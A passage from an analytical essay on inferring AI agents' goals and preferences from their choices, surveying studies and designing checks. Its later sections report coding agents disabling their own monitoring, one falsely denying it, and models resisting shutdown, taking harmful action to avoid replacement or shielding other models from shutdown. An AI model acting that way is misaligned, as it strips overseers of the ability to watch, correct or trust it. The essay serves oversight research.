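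For 88 per cent of pairs in the data used to fit it, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The figure was 79 per cent by a measure that ignores runs in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures again exclude near-ties.

The model did almost as well on agents that Brown and Young left out of the fitting. Its error, measured by how far the predicted probabilities diverged from the observed ones, was 0.153 for these agents and 0.151 for the full data. Guessing that all three results were equally likely gave an error of 0.368, and a version of the model that considered only the last stage of training gave 0.207. Constants fitted only to agents with one stage of training also gave useful predictions for agents with two, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as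 the full model, which suggests that order had a fairly small effect overall.

Brown and Young used one type of small network and trained each agent only once, so larger systems may not follow the same rules. Their results also don't show why an agent approached a cross. The agents could find their way through unfamiliar mazes, so they weren't repeating a fixed series of movements. But they might have pursued crosses as a goal or had a habit of approaching anything that looked like one. To distinguish a goal from a habit, researchers would have to change what happens when an agent reaches a cross, and these agents could learn of such a change only by experiencing it.

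### A known goal but unknown beliefs

Even if an observer knows an agent's goal, the agent's behaviour in a new environment may be hard to predict because its beliefs are unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much the observer can still predict. They assume that the observer can see the utility of each outcome, that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and that it makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.

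They also assume grounding, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in its training environment. This may be reasonable if the agent tried every decision many times during training. But grounding doesn't guarantee that the agent knows why its decisions had those effects, or what effects they would have in other environments.

An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two decisions, the two conditions are equivalent.

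Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient. Two types have blood pressure level 1, and the other three have level 0. At level 1, treatment 1 works for both types, while treatment 0 works for only one.

The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The training data show what each treatment does for the 40 per cent of patients who were already at that level. The other 60 per cent may differ in other ways that affect the outcome, such as fitness, so the data don't show what each treatment would do for them once their blood pressure changed.

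To find the lowest possible advantage of one treatment over the other, we assume that it fails for all of these other patients and that its rival works for all of them:

Treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4  
Treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Each treatment's lowest possible advantage over the other is below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that fit the training data exactly. In one, treatment 0 works for 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment 1 for 80 per cent. In the other, treatment 0 works for 80 per cent and treatment 1 for 40 per cent. The AI could have learned either model, so it might choose either treatment.

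The result would be different if the new conditions had been common during training. Suppose 90 per cent of the patients had been at level 1. Suppose also that those for whom treatment 1 worked were 80 per cent of all patients, and those for whom treatment 0 worked were 40 per cent. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 would be

0.8 − (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.3

and the AI would have to choose it. Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact when a change sets some variable to a known value. Whenever the test fails to rule out a decision, some causal model fits the data and makes that decision the best. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no decision can be ruled out. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities.

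The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility exactly, in both the old and new environments. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that may overlook small differences, so the observer rules out a decision only if another is better by more than a set margin. This allows for some imprecision, but it doesn't cover an AI that has learned always to give treatment 1 out of habit, and might keep giving it even if its own causal model favoured treatment 0.

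They also relax the assumptions about the agent's beliefs and goal. If its beliefs only approximately match the training data, the lower bounds in one calculation fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90 per cent of the good outcomes the observer records, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. Without any assumption about how the agent's goal relates to the recorded outcomes, both bounds fall to −1, so the observer can infer nothing from the data about what the agent will choose. In every version, the observer starts with the effects of all possible decisions in training, which is far more information than a log that ends at "Continue" contains.

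### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

Researchers have tested inverse reinforcement learning on language models by training the models on a known reward and then trying to recover it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. They then searched for a reward function that scores the trained model's non-toxic text above toxic text from the original model. The function is a weighted sum of features from the network's internal representation of the text, and the method gives double weight to errors that score toxic text higher.

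The recovered reward functions matched human labels of toxic or non-toxic on 84 per cent of test sentences for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

They also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent after training on the known reward. For the larger one, it fell only from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent with the known reward. The recovered rewards therefore worked about as well as the known one, but the larger model was a weak test because even the known reward barely reduced its toxicity.

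Several reward functions classified the sentences about equally well. Some gave high rewards to non-toxic text, while others heavily penalized toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because developers can choose the function that suits their purpose. For an observer who wants to know what the model itself values, the variety is a familiar problem, because many reward functions can fit the same policy.

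In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by estimating a probability distribution over reward functions. They treated each reply as a single choice, with the prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action. They paired a reply from the trained model with one from the original model, and used the logit model, with rewards as utilities, to calculate the probability of preferring the trained model's reply. They divided the pairs into five rounds, using the distribution from each round as the prior for the next.

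For toxicity, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's reply in 75 per cent of test pairs with a one-billion-parameter model and 77 per cent with an eight-billion-parameter model. In a second test, with models trained to be helpful, both figures were about 73 per cent.

Retraining revealed errors that these scores could miss. When Bou and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model on the reward inferred after the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the known reward did.

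The range of plausible reward functions also narrowed over the five rounds, but a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate. Five rounds of inference produced a much narrower range than a single round, while accuracy on pairs stayed about the same, at 75 per cent compared with 76 per cent. Bou and colleagues also report that the method was less certain about text unlike its training data, with a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from that data. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the reward is a weighted sum of features, so uncertainty about the weights automatically matters more when the features are far from average.

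Neither study shows that a language model has a goal of avoiding toxicity. The trained model never chose between its own reply and the original model's. The researchers paired the replies afterwards and treated each pair as a choice. The recovered rewards describe how training changed the text, and retraining another copy of the model with them can produce a similar change. A goal, a habit of avoiding certain words, or imitation of polite writers could have produced the same replies. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the consequences of a reply, for instance by giving the model a task in which quoting an insult would help prevent harm.

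### Evidence from inside the network

In the earlier poker example, Alice's call could have come from a wish to win or a wish to lose, and only the procedure behind the call could show which. Similarly, researchers could look inside a coding agent for a representation of what its next action will lead to. If the agent represented the repaired software before it continued, that would be some evidence for a goal, but not conclusive evidence, because an agent can also represent an outcome it is trying to avoid or one that doesn't affect its decision.

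Researchers can alter an agent's representations to test how they affect its decision. Suppose they made the agent represent repair as impossible. If it then reported the failure, the expected outcome would seem to be guiding its choice. If it continued as before, but stopped when they removed its representation of the failed test, a habit would be more likely.

Some tools for finding such representations already exist. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, which translates a language model's internal activity into the concepts it represents partway through processing. The new lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary. Identifying an intermediate step is easier than establishing that a model wants something.

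Internal evidence is becoming more important because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An observer who reads only such a model's notes and actions could miss the considerations that led it to choose "Continue".

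The same update describes a change of priorities for Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. The team had long aimed to explain a network's mechanisms completely, but this proved difficult, and it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

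Translating internal activity into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. But Lindsey's team considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard against misbehaviour. If one of these tools suggested that the coding agent continued because it planned to edit the test, an overseer should treat that as a hypothesis, which they could test by locking the test file, telling the agent it was locked, and seeing whether the agent still continued.

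## What do the observed choices of language models show?

Researchers can offer a language model thousands of menus at little cost, so most of the evidence about models' preferences comes from repeated small choices rather than from single acts by agents at work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models from ten developers for about $800. Each model wrote its choice on the first line of its reply and then had to start on the chosen task, whereas many earlier studies had only asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

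### Choosing a task and starting it

The models chose from three kinds of menu. One kind offered a short and a long version of the same task, with twice as many items in the long version. Three of the tasks used in these menus were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors.

Another menu offered models two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora and covered nine categories, from troubleshooting to relationship advice. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. The researchers let models choose what to write about, then had a model invent a question that might have prompted each piece of writing.

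The last menu offered two work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Here the researchers cut each reply off after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but the models hadn't been told this when they chose.

Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks that required the same amount of text, so they weren't simply avoiding long answers. This difference tended to be larger in models with greater general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

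Nearly every model ranked leisure questions highest, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for every model. A typical model would choose its top-ranked category over its bottom-ranked one about 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The fitted scores imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Among the work assignments, models favoured professional, scientific and technical jobs over real estate, though their rankings differed more for work than for questions.

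Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", and suggest that models which once flattered their users now avoid saying anything. But the model had to answer one of two questions, so its choice doesn't show what it would do if a user asked only the uncomfortable one, which it might answer honestly.

It is also hard to tell why the models favored leisure questions. Left alone, they mostly wrote contemplative essays, and the leisure questions were designed to prompt that kind of writing. The choices don't show whether a model picks such a question because it wants to write the answer or because the same tendency that produces contemplative text also makes it pick the question.

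Making the models do the tasks they choose rules out some empty answers. Wang and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose truthfully. But the experimenter already knows that people want money, whereas the experiment with models is meant to test whether a model cares which task it gets.

### The first option on the list

Some models mostly picked whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and corrected for this bias with a version of the logit model. If i is listed before j, then

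P(i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ + α))

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the utilities of the two tasks and α is the advantage of being first. For Llama 3.3 70B choosing between work assignments, α was so large that the odds of picking the first of two equally good options were 257 to 1. Reasoning helped. On the work assignments, a bias of average size would turn an even choice into about 64 to 36 for models that can reason before answering, and about 92 to 8 for the rest.

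The researchers also counted cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. More capable models had fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.67 on the questions. However, the count uses raw choices, which still contain order bias. If the options were randomly ordered, a model that always picked the first one would produce cycles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes for the three choices are cycles. A model that had no preference among the three tasks and chose at random would produce cycles just as often.

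When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest order bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the questions and was only −0.25 on the work assignments. They still prefer the full figures, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable if the concern is that someone could exploit the model. An observer would have to offer each pair several times in both orders to find out whether the model's ranking of the tasks is itself cyclic. The corrected scores can't show this, because they give each task a single number, which rules out cycles.

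Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured such effects more directly. They described investment portfolios by their expected return and risk, and had 12 models choose between them by producing one token, such as "A" or "B". A language model gives every possible token a score, u, and produces a token with probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where the temperature, τ, controls how random the output is. This is the logit model again, but researchers with access to a model's internals can read the scores instead of estimating them.

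Under this formula, if A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, a model choosing between them picks A 52.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 73 per cent at 0.1, and almost always at 0.01. Repeating the choice a hundred times at the lowest temperature and getting the same pick each time would show only which score was higher, not how strong the preference is. Any definition of preference based on how often a model picks an option therefore depends partly on a setting that the user controls.

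All 12 models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. They ranked portfolios consistently and rejected those that were plainly worse. But moving an option to another place on the menu could change its score, and adding a plainly worse third portfolio could change the odds between the first two, which the logit model doesn't allow. These shifts matter most when a choice is close. At a temperature of 1, adding 0.5 to the gap between two scores changes an even choice to 62 to 38, but raises the probability of a choice the model already made 95 per cent of the time to only 97 per cent. An observer can therefore trust the direction of a strong preference more than its size, and should put little weight on a weak preference seen on a single menu.

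### Preferences that don't motivate

Utilities fitted to a model's choices can predict its other choices very well but be of little use for predicting the rest of its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving different animals, or adopting different policies. They fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict the rest, with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. Accuracy was at least 88.9 per cent for every model on every group of outcomes.

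The next experiment tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a supposed competition. It was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes.

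| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for a strong effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed. Larger differences in utility didn't lead to better writing, even when the prospect was saving 1,000 lives.

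Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it. But a model that cared about the outcomes might still have behaved this way if it doubted that any sponsor would save 1,000 people because of an essay, since it would then have little reason to try harder. A weaker explanation is that effort was no burden to the model, so it did its best for any outcome it valued at all and the two entries were equally good. In that case an appeal for effort couldn't have improved the entries, but it did in 25 of the 28 combinations.

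Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so a stated outcome can affect their writing. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing may reflect a trained reaction to certain topics rather than a weighing of consequences. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar result from earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

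### Direct questions and play

Researchers have also compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific situations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then put them in charge of an imaginary car that had to hit someone. Small changes to the prompt often changed the choice, but some of these different choices are consistent with each other. For example, in one version the car would hit two people instead of one, and a model can consistently be willing to sacrifice one person, but not two, to save five. Wang and colleagues add that the scenarios were as hypothetical as the questions, so both parts of the study measured what models say.

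Games provide a stricter comparison because each move affects what happens next. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play three games of up to five rounds. In each round, the model and a scripted partner each chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The prompt described the rule the partner would follow.

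The researchers assumed that a model values the result of a game according to

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + gE

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental benefit. The weight on earnings is m, and a is the share of it that goes to the partner. A positive q means that the model dislikes inequality, and g is the weight on the environment.

A move depends on planning as well as on these weights. Take a two-round game in which each token paid into the fund returns 0.6 to the player who paid it and 0.8 to the other player, and the partner copies the model's previous move. Paying in a token in the first round costs the model 0.4 immediately but gains it 0.8 in the second round, when the partner copies it. A model that cares only about its own earnings will therefore pay if it plans ahead and discounts the second round by a factor above 0.5, but will keep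 the token if it considers only the current round. A generous model that considers only the current round will pay if a is above one third, because 0.8a is then more than 0.4(1 − a).

A model might pay in the first round because it is generous or because it is thinking ahead. The second round is the last, so only a generous model would pay then.

To allow for such differences, Abels and colleagues fitted the preferences together with five other numbers. One is the discount factor, and another, ω, is the probability that the model considers only the current round. The precision determines how reliably the model picks better moves, and a further number captures any tendency to repeat the last move. Finally, ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the model picks at random. The probability of a move x is

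P(x) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p₁(x) + ωp₂(x)] + ε/11

where p₁ is the probability of x if the model plans to the end of the game, p₂ is the probability if it considers only the current round, and 11 is the number of possible moves.

The models also answered 15 sets of one-off questions, most of which economists and psychologists use to measure people's preferences. Many involved dividing money or paying for an environmental benefit. The answers suggested that all three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, and gave the environment considerable weight. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's earnings and usually gave the environment much less weight than their answers had suggested.

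Even in the final round of every game, the models kept more for themselves than their answers to the questions predicted. Poor planning doesn't explain the difference, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

Abels and colleagues instructed language models on what to value, then estimated the models' preferences and planning habits from their moves in one game. They used these estimates, without changes, to predict moves in another game. The predictions were generally at least as accurate as those that assumed the model pursued its instructed priorities perfectly.

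The effect of the instructions varied between games. When the prompt told models to care only about the environment, which should give a weight of 1, the average fitted weight was 0.88 in one game and 0.99 in another, but 0.42 in a game about a shared resource.

These estimates depend on the form Abels and colleagues chose for the model they fitted. They acknowledge that fitting preferences and planning together doesn't prove there is only one way to separate them, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Their method favours explanations in which the language model plans well and nearly maximises its utility, and departs from these only when the moves require it. They used only one description of each game, so other wordings might have produced different weights.

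### Choosing and pricing

Even two direct questions about the same options can lead to different rankings. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, such as an 80 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. People often chose the gamble with the likelier, smaller prize but demanded a higher price to sell the one with the larger prize.

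In a preregistered experiment with 28 pairs of gambles, four language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all sometimes chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Each choice and each price came from a separate conversation. On the lowest reasoning settings, the models did this in 38.9 per cent of comparisons and did the opposite in only 9.5 per cent, so their choices and prices implied different rankings 48.4 per cent of the time. Random answers would disagree about as often, but equally often in each direction. On the highest reasoning settings, disagreements fell to 30.7 per cent of comparisons, and most were still of the first kind.

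The models rarely made this mistake when one gamble was better in every respect, so they weren't simply failing to understand the options. Perhaps they focus on the chance of winning when choosing and on the size of the prize when setting a price. An observer who used only one of these methods would have found a fairly orderly ranking and had no reason to doubt it. Similarly, in Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis experiments, adding a probability to the prompt seemed to change the costs that models acted on.

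### What a one-step choice leaves out

Buchanan and Foster compare one-token choices to the fast, associative judgements that people make without deliberating. They wanted to measure a model's default attitude to risk, and limiting it to one token is useful for that purpose. But an agent working on a task can reason for a long time, look things up, and change its plan after seeing the result of its first action.

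In a forced-choice study, the experimenter writes the list of options and can check that the model has read it. An agent working on a task has to find its own options, so an observer can't be sure that a coding agent, for example, considered editing the test. A forced choice also removes options that matter in practice, such as asking for help or handing the job back.

Wang and colleagues gave different language models free time. When asked only to write, the models produced very similar essays. When they had a computer and web access, they chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. This suggests that the essays alone would have made the models' tastes look more alike than they were.

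Long jobs also give an agent more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests and began to monitor whole trajectories as well as single actions. Good results on short tests are therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave after hours of work. However, an observer of a long job usually has only one trajectory and no control over the options the agent is given.

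### Agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its own coding agents had weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour. As ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes them, one agent suppressed alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and took this as a reason to stop the alerts as well. The other removed a monitor from a program it was moving, to make the program match an existing version, and then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

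Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine instructions allowed them not to. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, which roughly means that the agents pushed too hard to complete their tasks. But it had no satisfying explanation yet and had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

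Both agents had thought about the safeguards, so they probably didn't weaken them by accident. Beyond that, their actions show little about what they wanted. An agent may remove a monitor because it prefers not to have one, or because it wants the program to match the existing version and has no view about monitoring. In the second case, the removal is only a step towards something else, as "Continue" was for the coding agent that meant to repair the fault.

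As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent wants to avoid monitoring. An agent that wants this removes the monitor in one job out of 100, since it usually has no good opportunity. Other agents remove it in one job out of 1,000, because they read an instruction too broadly. After seeing one removal, the observer should raise the probability to about 9 per cent.

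The false denial is further evidence. If an agent that wanted to avoid monitoring would deny the removal four times out of five, and another agent would do so by mistake one time out of five, the probability that this agent wanted to avoid monitoring rises to about 29 per cent. That is enough to justify an investigation, but a misread instruction is still the more likely explanation. Different starting numbers could easily reverse this conclusion, and nobody outside the company has good estimates of them.

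The two cases also don't count as a repeated choice, because they involved different models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, doing different jobs. The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. To calculate how often this happens, an observer would need to know how many similar jobs ended with monitoring still on. People investigate and publish the failures, so a list of incidents can make a rare mistake look common.

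### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

Researchers can repeat a test, and in 2025 they used repeated tests to argue about whether AI models were trying to preserve themselves. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI agents, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working.

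The group's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. How often a model did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, which normally contains the developer's instructions, than in the user's message.

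Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the same set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. Gemini stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the maths, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In another version, the models did not have to shut down until they had finished the problems, and they always complied.

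Palisade's researchers agreed that the models were mainly trying to finish the task, and replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. They disputed one result, because in their own tests, telling models that shutdown took precedence over everything else had reduced the resistance but not eliminated it.

The results with clearer instructions show that an instruction can outweigh whatever made the models resist shutdown, but they don't show what that was. A model that mildly preferred to stay on, but more strongly preferred to follow instructions, would also stop resisting. The version with shutdown after the task has the same weakness, because it included a clear instruction to shut down. A more direct test would give a model no remaining task and no instruction about shutdown, and check whether it interfered with being shut down.

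Anthropic ran a similar test in simulated office scenarios. Most of the models tested took harmful action to prevent their replacement, even when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system had the same goals as they did. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this behavior came from a desire to survive. Some models reasoned badly about what was good for the company, and some suspected that the scenario was not what it seemed.

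The dispute also concerned how much the motive matters. Nanda distinguished an agent that resists shutdown because of the task in its prompt from one with a lasting goal of its own. If the prompt supplies the goal, another line in the prompt can limit it. His critics answered that staying on is useful for almost any task, so agents might work this out anew each time and resist shutdown without any lasting wish to survive. Both arguments are sound, but they support different predictions. Nanda's distinction helps predict how an agent will behave when its instructions change, while his critics were concerned with cases where nobody thought to write the necessary instruction.

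A third kind of case has even more possible explanations. Fortune (2026) reported University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way people protect one another, be averse to harming other agents in general, or feel something like solidarity with other AIs. Testing whether models also protect a person or a useful database could help distinguish these explanations. If a model protected only other AIs, that would be the strongest evidence for solidarity.

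### Checks that separate the explanations

The agent that removed its monitor could have misread an instruction, pursued the task too hard, copied the existing version without asking whether it should, or wanted to avoid being watched. An observer who can restart the agent from a saved copy can look for evidence that distinguishes these explanations.

| Check | Result expected if the agent was only doing its task badly | Result expected if it wanted to avoid monitoring |
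|---|---|---|
| Repeat the job many times with different wording | Removal is rare, or depends on the wording | Removal is common whatever the wording |
| Say plainly that the monitor must stay | Removal stops | Removal continues, or the agent weakens the monitor in another way |
| Copy from a version that has a monitor | The agent keeps the monitor | The agent still removes it |
| Replace the monitor with an ordinary part that looks just as unnecessary | The agent removes the part about as often | The agent removes the monitor more often |
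| Make removal harm the program | The agent keeps the monitor | The agent accepts some harm |
| Add the option of asking a person | The agent asks if it is unsure | The agent avoids asking |
| Change what happens after an alert | No difference | Removal is more common when an alert could get the agent stopped |

None of these checks is decisive alone. A plain instruction to keep the monitor would also stop an agent that dislikes monitoring but dislikes disobedience more, as in the shutdown tests. An agent might accept harm to the program because it hadn't noticed the harm. And most of the results in the right-hand column could be missing if the agent behaves well because it recognises the repeated jobs as tests.

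The comparison with an ordinary part is probably the most useful, because it keeps the instructions and the difficulty of the job the same and changes only what the part does. If agents discard unneeded parts of every kind, their treatment of monitors needs no special explanation. Changing the consequences of an alert works similarly and tests the preference that most worries an overseer.

When the agent falsely denied removing the monitor, it may have lied or lost track of what it had done during a long job. An observer could test this by asking copies of the agent the same question, giving some the full record of their actions and others only a short summary. If only the copies with the summary deny removing the monitor, the original probably made a mistake. If copies that have just read about the removal still deny it, forgetfulness can't be the reason.
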